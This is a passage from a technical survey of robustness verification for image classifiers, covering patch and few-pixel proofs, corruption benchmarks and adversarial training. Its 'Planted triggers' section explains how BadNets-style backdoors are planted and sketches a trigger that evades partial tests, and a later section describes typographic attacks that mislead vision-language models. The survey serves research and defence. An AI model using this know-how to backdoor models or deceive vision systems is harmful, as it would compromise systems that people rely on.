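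Some of the "robust" verdicts are also uncertain. With a 2 by 2 patch and a limit of 0.3, the paper reports the largest network as robust on all 30 images, but 0.15% of the queries timed out. Unless the team settled those queries another way, at least one of the 30 images should count as undecided.

### Why patches of one colour can be easier

Guo and colleagues claim that checking robustness to patches is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even if the patch has only one colour. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution (here, a counterexample) is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. They argue that the problem is hard because it is a special case of another NP-complete problem, but this doesn't prove it, since special cases can be easy. For example, white patches in whole-pixel positions are also a special case, and checking them takes only 676 runs.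 The claim may still be true, because Guo and colleagues also allow positions between pixels.

Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, compare free patches with patches of one colour. They study networks whose hidden neurons output only −1 or +1, depending on the sign of a weighted sum. They prove that deciding whether a free patch can change the label is NP-complete by turning a standard logic puzzle into a network. Each pixel in the patch represents a true-or-false variable, and a pattern that changes the label solves the puzzle. The proof lets the patch cover the whole image, so it doesn't show that a 3 by 3 patch is hard to check.

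A tester can check robustness to a patch of one colour in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. With the patch in a fixed position, each neuron in the first layer computes a sum of the form *mv* + *q*, where *v* is the patch's colour and *m* and *q* are constants. The neuron's output can therefore change at only one colour, −*q*/*m*. Later layers receive only these outputs, so they can't change at any other colour. The tester can list these colours and run the network once for each range between them.

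In Goyal and Dutta's example, the first layer has two neurons with the sums 2*v* + 2 and 2*v* + 3. Their outputs change at −1 and −1.5, so three runs cover every value of *v*. Since a real pixel can't be negative, one run would be enough. A digit network with 200 neurons in its first layer would need at most 201 runs per position, or 135,876 for all positions of a 3 by 3 patch. This method doesn't work for ReLU networks, because their scores keep changing between turning points, and later layers can add more of them.

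### A few pixels anywhere

*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) drew attention to the smallest possible mark, a single pixel. The attack starts with random combinations of position and colour, mixes them to produce new ones and keeps those that work best. It needs only the network's scores. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has about 17 billion combinations, so a directed search is much faster than trying them all. On a digit image, trying a white pixel in each of the 784 positions is quick, and if none of them fools the network, this proves that no single added white pixel can fool it on that image.

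In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) point out that one-pixel attacks often need too many queries to be practical. Their tool automatically generates a search program that needs significantly fewer.

Proofs for several pixels have to cover a huge number of pixel sets. Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented an early tool for this, Calzone, at SPLASH (2023), a programming conference. Calzone checks large blocks of pixels that together contain every small set. For example, the four pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, and three checks on the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover them all. In each check, every pixel in the block can take any value. If the verifier can't prove that a block is safe, Calzone divides it into smaller blocks. Once a block is down to the permitted number of pixels, a complete verifier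 decides whether it is safe.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a faster successor, CoVerD, which can start with blocks of different sizes and predicts which arrangement will take the least time. Both tools waste computation because they let all the pixels in a block change at once.

Suppose the correct label leads by 1, and changing six pixels in a block could reduce that lead by at most 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. If all six change, the lead could fall to −0.4, so the verifier can't prove the property. If only two may change, the lead could fall by at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2.

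Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, build this calculation into bound propagation. They show that adding up the largest contributions gives the exact worst case whenever the lead is a weighted sum of the pixels. In a real network, the verifier applies the calculation to its straight-line limits. They also examine a simpler shape that contains all the permitted images. With many pixels, it has almost the same volume as the smallest convex set containing those images, but it gives much looser bounds. In the example, using it would double the largest contribution and give a loss of 1, which leaves no lead. The exact calculation made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

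*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem another way. One check can cover every set of up to five changed pixels that includes a particular pixel. If all 784 such checks succeed, they cover all 2.4 trillion sets. Requiring a particular pixel also improves the bounds. In the example with six pixels, if one of the two changed pixels must be the last, the largest loss is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.8.

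Deng and colleagues tested nine of their MNIST networks on 100 images each, allowing up to six pixels to change to any value. They first ran an attack and removed the images with a known counterexample. The table totals their results for the 900 network-image pairs. The last column includes a few images that the networks misclassified before any change.

| Pixels changed | Proved | Not proved | Removed before verification |
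|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 806 | 0 | 94 |
| 4 | 727 | 4 | 169 |
| 5 | 575 | 62 | 263 |
| 6 | 345 | 209 | 346 |

The paper's main rates exclude the removed images. For five pixels, it reports proofs of robustness for about 87% of the remaining images on fully connected networks and 86% on convolutional ones. The MNIST networks were provably robust in 64% of all 900 combinations. Small networks can therefore withstand any change to three pixels on about nine digits in ten, but their robustness falls quickly as more pixels change.

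With up to five changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch also proved 641 of 740 cases, including some from Fashion-MNIST. Of the earlier tools, CoVerD proved 100, and the version with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds proved 375. The short time limit may exaggerate the difference, because CoVerD's original tests allowed five hours per image. Deng and colleagues attribute FocusBranch's advantage on convolutional networks to its ability to run many checks at once on a graphics processor.

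### Training networks to withstand marks

The tools described so far check a finished network, but training can also make a network easier to certify. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) did this for free patches by extending interval bound propagation, as Guo and colleagues explain. For each patch position, the method lets the covered pixels range from 0 to 1 and calculates lower and upper limits on each label's score. Training then adjusts the weights to keep the correct label's lower limit above every other label's upper limit. Doing this for every position of a 3 by 3 patch on every MNIST training image would take about 40 million calculations per pass, so it helps to sample positions during training and check all of them at the end.

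Deng and colleagues' results give some idea of how well such training works against changes to a few pixels anywhere in the image. They trained one of their networks, which had 1,000 neurons, further with a certified defence against few-pixel changes. With five changed pixels, they proved robustness for 61 of the 100 images on the adapted network and 47 on the original. With six, the figures were 29 and 13. However, the attack failed on almost the same number of images on both networks. The figures were 70 and 68 for five pixels, and 60 and 59 for six. The extra training seems to have done more to make proofs easier to find than to make the network harder to attack.

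Another approach has the system classify many partial views of an image and take a vote. Suppose a system reads 28 vertical bands of a digit, each four columns wide, starting at each column in turn and wrapping around at the edge. A 5 by 5 patch can touch at most eight bands. If 23 bands vote for the digit 7 and 5 vote for the digit 1, the patch could at worst switch eight votes and make the result 15 to 13, so the label stays 7. If the original vote is 22 to 6, the patch could produce a tie, and the system can't guarantee the label.

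The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch and doesn't require analyzing the network's weights. But it applies only to the voting system, and the same network could still fail when it reads the whole image at once. Deng and colleagues say that methods based on hiding parts of the input give strong guarantees but make classification considerably slower. Here, classifying each digit takes 28 runs of the network instead of one.

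### Planted triggers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) planted a trigger in an MNIST classifier by adding a small mark to the bottom right corner of some training images and giving those images wrong labels. The mark was a single bright pixel in one version and a small pattern of bright pixels in another. The trained network output the planted label when the mark was present, but it still classified ordinary digits well, so its test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

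Trying a white pixel in all 784 positions would expose the single-pixel trigger on almost any digit. A test of 20 random positions would include the right one only about 2.6% of the time. Black patches would miss the trigger, as would any property that keeps marks away from the corners. The choice of reference image also matters, because if the trigger makes the network output 1, an image of a 1 keeps its label and passes.

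A trigger made of several pixels is harder to find. Suppose a network adds a large amount to the score for 1 only when this quantity is positive:

(sum of the four corner pixels of a 3 by 3 square) − (sum of its other five pixels) − 3

The square is in the bottom right of the image, where the background is black. If all four of its corner pixels are white, the quantity is 4 − 0 − 3 = 1, and the trigger works. With only three white pixels, the quantity is at most 0. With a solid white patch, it is 4 − 5 − 3 = −4. The network could therefore pass every test with one, two or three white pixels, and every test with a solid 3 by 3 patch. A property that allows any four pixels to change would expose the trigger, and so would one that allows the pixels in a 3 by 3 patch to take any values.

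A counterexample alone doesn't show that anyone planted a trigger, because ordinary networks also make mistakes when a few pixels change. A mark that produces the same wrong label on nearly every digit when placed in the same position is much more suspicious. If a verifier proves that an image of a 7 keeps its label when any five pixels change, no trigger of up to five pixels can work on that image, whatever its position or pattern.

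## Whether robustness to one change carries over to another

Robustness to brightness shifts does not logically imply robustness to added marks, or the reverse; classifiers A and B are counterexamples. Only measurements can show whether trained networks still tend to pass both tests or fail both. If they do, a tester could save work by running only one.

Robustness is guaranteed to carry over only from independent per-pixel changes to brightness shifts of the same size. A network that is robust to per-pixel changes of up to 0.3 may still fail under a brightness shift of 0.4 or an added white dot.

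### Fifteen corruptions of the same digits

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) altered the MNIST test images in 15 ways and ran six classifiers on every altered set. The corruptions include brightening, fog, blur, noise, rotation and several kinds of added mark. "Spatter" covers small areas with random splotches, "dotted line" and "zigzag" draw lines at random angles, and "stripe" inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle. They set each corruption to a strength that caused errors but left the digits readable, which they checked by eye.

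One classifier was an ordinary convolutional network. Three others used adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image to mislead the network, which then trains on the altered image. Defended 1 in the table used the best-known version of this training, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry and colleagues. Their best digit network still labeled more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Defended 2 and 3 shared a different design, and a second network generated the attacks for Defended 3. The last two classifiers were a capsule network, which groups neurons into small bundles, and ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which has a separate image generator for each digit and chooses the digit whose generator reproduces the image best.

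The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong.

| Test set | Ordinary | Defended 1 | Defended 2 | Defended 3 | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Brightness | 2.7 | 55.4 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 80.3 | 1.9 |
| Spatter | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Dotted line | 1.9 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Zigzag | 8.2 | 29.9 | 24.0 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
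| Stripe | 8.5 | 37.5 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 69.7 | 75.6 |

The ordinary network misread fewer than 3% of the brightened digits. Defended 2 misread almost 90%, which is what random guessing among ten digits would give. All three defended networks did worse than the ordinary one in every row. Over the 15 corruptions, their average error was about 20% to 22%, compared with 9% for the ordinary network. (The averages in the paper are slightly lower because they include the unaltered images.)

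Brightness results predicted spatter results poorly. ABS had the lowest error rate under brightness changes but the highest under spatter, while the capsule network had the lowest error rate under spatter but misread four-fifths of the brightened digits. Results with dotted lines were closer to the brightness results, as ABS and the ordinary network did best on both tests and Defended 2 did worst on both. Six classifiers are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results show that a classifier that does well under brightness changes still needs to be tested with marks.

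MNIST-C probably understates how often robustness to one change carries over to another, because Mu and Gilmer chose its 15 corruptions from 31 partly to avoid those that caused similar errors. The benchmark also uses only one altered version of each image, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of robustness than a proof of local robustness.

They also tested carry-over directly by training the ordinary network further on 30 of the 31 corruptions and testing it on the one left out. On average, accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When brightness was left out, errors on brightened digits rose from 2.7% to 5.0%, whereas training on brightness itself cut them to 0.7%. When stripes were left out, errors on striped digits rose from 8.5% to 24.6%. Errors on zigzags fell from 8.2% to 3.9% when zigzags were left out, probably because the training images included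 straight and dotted lines.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports a similar pattern for photographs. Training on altered images helped most when the alterations looked similar to the test corruption, and several recent training methods did significantly worse on corruptions unlike those in the usual benchmark.

A mathematical guarantee against one kind of change does not ensure robustness to brightness changes. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tested smoothed classifiers, which label many noisy copies of an image and take a vote. These classifiers come with a guarantee for changes measured in L2 distance. Their accuracy on MNIST-C's brightened digits ranged from 63.1% to 98.1% across seven ways of training the underlying network.

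### Treating each pixel as black or white

Mu and Gilmer explain the poor results of the defended networks by a shortcut that Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had described. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network can undo small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white before it does anything else:

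rounded pixel = 1 if *x* ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

On the simplified 7, rounding has these effects:

| Change | Background | Strokes | Image after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened by 0.3 | 0.3 becomes 0 | 1 stays 1 | The original 7 |
| Darkened by 0.3 | 0 stays 0 | 0.7 becomes 1 | The original 7 |
| Brightened by 0.6 | 0.6 becomes 1 | 1 stays 1 | All white |
| Darkened by 0.6 | 0 stays 0 | 0.4 becomes 0 | All black |
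| White dot added | 0 stays 0, but the dot stays 1 | 1 stays 1 | The 7 with its dot |

The rounding also removes every independent per-pixel change below 0.5, so all the speckled and checkered versions of the 7 within a limit of 0.3 round to the same image. Any classifier that rounds its input this way and labels that image correctly is therefore provably robust to these changes, whatever it has learned about digits.

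A different threshold doesn't remove the dot, because a white pixel is above any threshold below 1. It only changes how much brightening or darkening it takes to alter the thresholded image. A threshold of 0.7 preserves the 7 under brightening of almost 0.7 but darkening of only 0.3. On a real digit, brightening by 0.3 raises a grey edge pixel from 0.4 to 0.7, and the usual threshold of 0.5 then turns it white, which slightly thickens the stroke.

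Rounding makes a digit classifier more robust to moderate brightness changes. Classifier B, which adds up all the pixels, failed once brightening exceeded 0.015. With rounding, it would pass at every shift below 0.5 and would still ignore a 3 by 3 dot. Above 0.5, however, rounding erases the digit completely, while an ordinary network still receives a light digit on a grey background.

This fits the MNIST-C results. A network that withstands nearly all per-pixel changes of up to 0.3 should also withstand a uniform shift of 0.3, so the brightness corruption was almost certainly larger than 0.3, though Mu and Gilmer don't give its size.

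Schott and colleagues measured the effect of the shortcut by running many different attacks on several networks. The table shows the percentage of digits that the network still labeled correctly under every attack within the limit, and how many changed pixels were enough to make it mislabel half the digits.

| Classifier | Up to 0.3 per pixel | L2 up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels | Pixels needed for half |
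|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Ordinary design with rounding | 64 | 3 | 38 | 11 |
| Mądry's network | 88 | 35 | 0 | 4 |
| ABS | 8 | 80 | 78 | 22 |
| ABS with rounding | 77 | 39 | 82 | 36 |

Mądry's network was the best of the five against small changes to every pixel but the worst against large changes to a few. Its training had made it more vulnerable to this kind of mark. Changing four pixels was enough to make it misclassify half the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

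Rounding alone raised the ordinary design's score in the per-pixel test from 0% to 64%. Schott and colleagues conclude that Mądry's network does not do much better. The typical per-pixel change needed to fool each network was 0.34, which supports their conclusion, but Mądry's network scored 88%, which suggests that adversarial training achieves more than rounding does.

### When an attack misses the weakness

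Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a network trained with Mądry's method and found a softer form of rounding in its first layer. Many of that layer's filters compute ReLU(*x* − 0.3) multiplied by a constant, so the output for a black pixel stays at 0 until the pixel's value rises above 0.3.

These filters can mislead a tester. The usual attacks calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the scores, then change the image in the most damaging direction. If a pixel is black, a tiny change has no effect, so the attack gets no signal to change it further, even though turning it white would have a large effect. Researchers call this gradient masking.

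Schott and colleagues report that, with an L2 limit of 1.5, Mądry's network correctly labeled 88% of digits under the usual kind of attack but 37% under an attack that uses only the network's final labels. A tester who ran only the usual attack would have wrongly concluded that the network had become robust to L2 changes as well. A complete verifier avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on the effect of tiny changes.

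### Training against several changes at once

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some settings, including every kind of change in the training can't make a classifier robust to all of them. In their example, an input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the correct label, and many weak features that each carry only a little information about the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.02 for one label and −0.02 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Their total averages +200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time. Shifting every weak feature by 0.04 in the same direction, like a small brightness change, can reverse the total. Changing a single feature by 2 hardly affects the total but can reverse the strong feature. A classifier can rely on the total or on the strong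 feature, but either choice fails under one of the two changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can do better than guessing when its error rates for the two kinds of change are averaged. They point out that the task is much simpler than real image recognition, so the proof doesn't establish that the same conflict is unavoidable for digits.

They then trained digit networks against three limits: 0.3 per pixel, an L2 distance of 2 and an L1 distance of 10. The last limit is just large enough to allow a solid 3 by 3 white dot. The table gives the percentage of digits still labeled correctly under attack.

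| Trained against | Up to 0.3 per pixel | L2 up to 2 | L1 up to 10 | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel changes only | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| L2 changes only | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| L1 changes only | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| All three | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |

Robustness carried over well between L2 and L1, whose limits both allow large changes to a few pixels. It hardly carried over between either of these and small changes to every pixel. The network trained on all three reached 52.4% in the last column, partly because it too had learned the rounding shortcut. If the three kinds of training had not conflicted, it could have reached 71.8%, the weakest of the three specialised results.

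*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) narrowed this gap by changing the attack used in training. Tramèr and Boneh's method runs a separate attack for each distance and trains on the most damaging result. Maini and colleagues use a single attack that tries a change of each kind at each step and keeps the most damaging one. With the same three limits, their network resisted every attack on 58.4% of digits. The separate-attack method reached 42.1% in Maini and colleagues' tests, which used different attacks and settings from Tramèr and Boneh's. The new network also had fewer rounding filters in its first layer.

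The network was still less robust to per-pixel changes alone than one that Maini and colleagues trained only for that test, resisting attacks on 62.7% of digits compared with 90.3%. Later methods have the same difficulty. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) discusses a quicker approach, which briefly trains a network on L1 changes after it has been trained against per-pixel changes, and warns that the network may lose some of its original robustness. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) finds that a network with many robustness proofs in L-infinity may have few in L2, and vice versa. Training for both improved the combined result.

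Some images are easier than others under every change. Tramèr and Boneh found that, on most images, their jointly trained networks resisted either all kinds of change or none. If such a network passes one test on a clearly written 7, it is therefore more likely to pass another on the same 7.

### Two changes on the same image

A classifier that passes the brightness and dot tests separately may still fail when an image of a 7 is both brightened and dotted. Suppose the correct label's score leads by 1, the permitted brightening can reduce the lead by 0.6, and the permitted dot can reduce it by 0.7. The classifier passes both tests, but if the reductions add up, the two changes together can lower the lead to −0.3, and the classifier mislabels the image.

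Tramèr and Boneh studied a milder combination, in which using more of one change allows less of the other. Half the brightening and half the dot would reduce the lead in this example by 0.65, which is less than the full dot alone would. They prove that for classifiers that only compare weighted sums, such mixtures of pixel changes never do more harm than the most harmful single change. The proof doesn't extend to rotating or moving the image. One digit-recognition network withstood attacks on 83.8% of images when the attack could use either per-pixel changes or rotations with small movements, but not both. That fell to 62.6% when the attack could mix reduced versions of the two.

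### From digits to photographs

Photographs contain many medium values, so a network that rounded every pixel to black or white would lose much of the picture. Adversarial training therefore has a different effect on photographs than on digits. Mu and Gilmer note that it greatly improves accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the opposite of what they found on digits.

Robustness to one kind of change carries over unevenly to others. Maini and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 only against per-pixel changes of up to 0.03. It classified 57.3% of photographs correctly under L2 attacks, close to the 61.6% for a network trained against L2 attacks, but only 16.0% under L1 attacks, which can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

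More recent results for colour changes are encouraging. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that a network trained only against per-pixel changes was 51.4% accurate under per-pixel attacks, 62.5% under attacks that recolour the image and 14.9% under attacks that slightly bend it. Some of the carry-over to recolouring may be automatic, since a slight recolouring can fall within the per-pixel limit. Further training that included bent images raised accuracy under bending attacks to 57.8% but lowered accuracy under per-pixel attacks to 44.3%.

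Hu and colleagues found that a training method called AugMix helped ResNet50 handle brightness changes, although AugMix rotates, moves and mixes images rather than simulating light. They also found that accuracy on normal photographs does not reliably predict accuracy when brightness changes. ResNet50 led the older GoogleNet by about 10 percentage points on the originals, but by less than 1 point at 2.9 times the original brightness.

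### Current models and brightness

These brightness figures come from networks trained on ImageNet and shouldn't be applied to current models, which are trained on far larger collections of web images. *LAION-C* (2025) explains that such collections already contain most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the photographic benchmark from which Mu and Gilmer took their brightness corruption. Recent models score so highly on benchmarks of that generation that the scores no longer distinguish well between them.

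Models may score high because they saw the same corruptions in training, so high scores don't establish that robustness now carries over. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network also became very good at classifying brightened digits once it had trained on them. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six distortions designed to be unlike anything in web collections. These proved difficult for the best models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o, as we would expect if robustness to familiar changes carries over only partly to new ones.

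Vision-language models such as Gemini and GPT-4o take an image and a written question and answer in words. A single accuracy figure can hide how a corruption affects them. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 such models on multiple-choice questions with 19 types of corruption at five strengths, and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a slight change to the images turns five correct answers wrong and seven wrong answers correct. Accuracy rises to 82%, although 12 answers have changed and five images are now counterexamples to the true-label property. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports the largest loss of accuracy across 133 corrupted settings, because an average can hide a severe failure in one of them.

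### Current models and written marks

Unlike digit classifiers, models that can read text can be misled by the meaning of a mark. Researchers usually test this by photographing an everyday object next to a handwritten note with the wrong word on it, such as a cup with a note that reads "clock". They call this a typographic attack.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects with handwritten notes for *SCAM*, covering hundreds of objects and words. The notes made vision-language models significantly less accurate, including the leading ones at the time. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which uses printed stickers to mislead a household robot, the *SCAM* tests covered 99 models and found an average drop in accuracy of 26%. Models with a larger language component were less vulnerable, so the average probably overstates the problem for the largest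 systems. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that words added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones, which makes this kind of mark easy to test.

Testing with a plain dot, a grey patch or a brightness change would not reveal this weakness. Small dots and patches are still reasonable tests for a digit reader, but the marks used to test a model that reads text need to include words.

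The newest evidence comes from *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 images of a sharply outlined word laid over a softly shaded one. People could read both words. At 512 by 512 pixels, six recent commercial models read the outlined word almost as well as people did, but they almost never read the whole shaded word. At 64 by 64 pixels, neither people nor models could read the outlined word, and the models read the shaded word accurately. The models could therefore read the shading, so the sharp outlines or the higher resolution must have interfered in the larger images. The experiment tested reading rather than object recognition, so it doesn't show how often an overlaid mark would make these models mislabel a photograph.

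*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes a defence against misleading text in images for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with descriptions. The paper's test images include text on neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and watermarks as well as sticky notes, because a defence that works on sticky notes could fail on other kinds of writing.

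## What a proved property does and does not guarantee

Suppose a verifier has proved that a classifier labels one image of a 7 correctly under every brightness shift of up to 0.1. If the proof is right, no shift in that range changes the label. Failed attacks and passed tests do not guarantee this.

The guarantee holds only for altered versions of that one image, and only if the verifier's description of the network matches the program that reads the digits.

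### Other images of the same digit

A property proved for one image of a 7 may not hold for another. Classifier B returns 8 when the pixel values add up to more than 110. The simplified 7 has 100 white pixels, so a 3 by 3 white dot raises the total to at most 109 and doesn't change the label. Someone with a thicker pen might write a 7 with 105 white pixels. B labels that image correctly too, but the same dot can raise its total to 114, and B then returns 8.

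In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how much the largest safe change varies between images. They tested 12 fully connected MNIST networks on the first 100 images from each of the training and test sets, leaving out any image that a network misclassified. For each remaining image, they looked for the largest limit on independent per-pixel changes at which a complete verifier could still prove robustness. They considered limits from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each result also settled many other limits, so they needed about 12 checks per image on average.

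The choice of limit changed which network looked better. At a limit of 0.012, about three grey levels, the network "net" was robust on 100% of the training images and "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At 0.04, about ten grey levels, "net" was robust on 49% and "relu_4_1024" on 66%. Images that withstood large changes on one network did not always do so on another. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means both networks ranked the images identically.

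For 11 of the 12 networks, the largest safe changes were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly low and a few are much higher. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Bosman and colleagues suggest using such a distribution to judge robustness on new images without verifying each one. This could estimate the share of new images that are robust, but it can't show whether a particular image is. With about 100 images per network, the statistical tests could miss moderate differences. Most of the networks with adversarial training did not follow the log-normal pattern.

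Faster verifiers make it practical to cover more reference images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, present BaVerLy, which proves the property for several images at once. It analyses each perturbation set separately through the early layers, then joins the sets that the network processes in similar ways and checks them together. If the joint check fails, BaVerLy removes one suspect image, checks it alone and continues with the rest. BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than checking the images one by one, and in the best case cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

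BaVerLy doesn't join the perturbation sets at the input because even similar digits have very different pixel values. The two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in L-infinity distance, and most images are much further from their nearest neighbour. If perturbations are limited to 0.1, the sets of two test images never overlap. 10,000 proofs would cover 10,000 separate regions, and a new digit would probably fall outside all of them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that proofs for a test set help designers compare networks but give no guarantee for unseen images.

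### Properties for every image

Only a classifier that gives every image the same label can keep its label unchanged around every possible image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore exclude images on which the network is unsure. They define confidence as the gap between the two highest scores, and ask how large it must be to guarantee that a given kind of change never alters the label.

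Classifier A picks the brighter of two pixels, and its confidence is the difference between them. A brightness shift of up to 0.1 changes that difference only if clipping occurs, and clipping can reduce it by at most 0.1. Every image with a confidence above 0.1 therefore keeps its label. The image (1, 0.95) has a confidence of 0.05, and a shift of 0.1 brings both pixels to 1, so the scores tie.

For real networks, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper limits on how confident a network must be in its answer for a given change never to cause a failure. It raises the lower limit when it finds a failure and reduces the upper limit when it completes a proof. In one test, the change was a black 3 by 3 square at the centre of the image. Within three hours, VHAGaR found exactly how confident an MNIST network had to be in the digit 2 for the square never to make it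 answer 3. Estimates from sampled images were about a third of that value, so they would have wrongly cleared many images that the square can make the network classify as a 3.

A system with such a threshold could check a new image's confidence instead of running the verifier again. But nobody has a formal description of the images that show digits, so the threshold has to hold for images of pure static too and may be higher than real digits require. The threshold is also meaningless without the share of real digits that exceed it, since multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 multiplies the threshold by 10 and changes no labels. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen add that verifiers for such properties can't yet handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

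### Robust mistakes

Under the original-prediction version, the program that always outputs "7" passes on every image, and a good classifier can pass even on an image it misclassifies.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use a classifier that gives every image the same label to show that a label can be too stable. They study the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which the digit changes but the classifier's label does not. A robustness proof can't detect this error, because it establishes that the label stays the same.

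They also give an example of an accurate classifier with this fault. The task is to decide whether a point in 500-dimensional space lies on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3. Their classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It gets nearly 100% of test points right, but if someone moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, it still labels the point "inner". A correct proof that those coordinates never affect the answer would therefore describe a defect.

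### Images in the set that show another digit

Requiring the true label of the reference image prevents the constant classifier from passing, but it doesn't help if the perturbation set includes images of other digits. To look for such images, Jacobsen and colleagues took a test digit and found the closest training image of a different digit. They could rotate the training image by up to 20 degrees, move it, slant it or resize it to improve the match. They then altered the test digit to bring it closer to the match, either by changing a few pixels or by changing every pixel by at most 0.3.

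The researchers made 100 images of each kind and asked 40 people to read a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. Of the 100 images with a few altered pixels, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 48 and on the original digit for 34, and there was no such agreement on the other 18. The successful changes affected about 26 pixels on average. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports 55 instead of 48 for a new digit but the same 34 and 18, which would add up to 107 images. The figure of 48 is therefore probably right for the 70% rule, and 55 may count every image on which a new digit got the most votes.

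The 2020 study also used a larger limit, and one of its authors edited 50 digits by hand. The table shows the published share of images that people read as a different digit.

| Largest change per pixel | Automatic changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The simplified 7 suggests why changes made by hand worked so much better with a limit of 0.4. An old stroke can fade to 0.6 while the background around it rises to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of 0.2. A new stroke can rise to 0.4 where the background stays at 0, which gives it twice the contrast of the old one. With a limit of 0.3, the old stroke keeps a contrast of at least 0.4 and the new one reaches only 0.3. With a limit of 0.1, the old stroke keeps at least 0.8 and the new one reaches only 0.1, so the original digit remains obvious.

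Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved it robust to changes of up to 0.4 on 87% of the test digits. It returned the original label for 96% of the automatically altered images, but matched people's labels on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels on 12%, about what random guessing would give. The proof was sound, but the property it established required the wrong answer for many of these images.

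Ordinary training caused fewer of these mistakes. At the 0.4 limit, people read 37 of the automatically altered images as a new digit. An ordinary network agreed with them on 51% of these images, Mądry's network on 16%, and the version of ABS that rounds its pixels on 8%. The fault is easy to see with rounding, because images of a 1 and a 4 can become identical once every pixel is black or white. In a further experiment, networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often, and even training against changes below 0.1 reduced agreement. Adding small rotations and movements to the training raised agreement, but not to the ordinary network's level.

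These results are a strong objection to proofs with limits of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel, and a much weaker one to the property with a limit of 0.1. They also support using brightness shifts, which can't add a new stroke.

### Counterexamples that a person would accept

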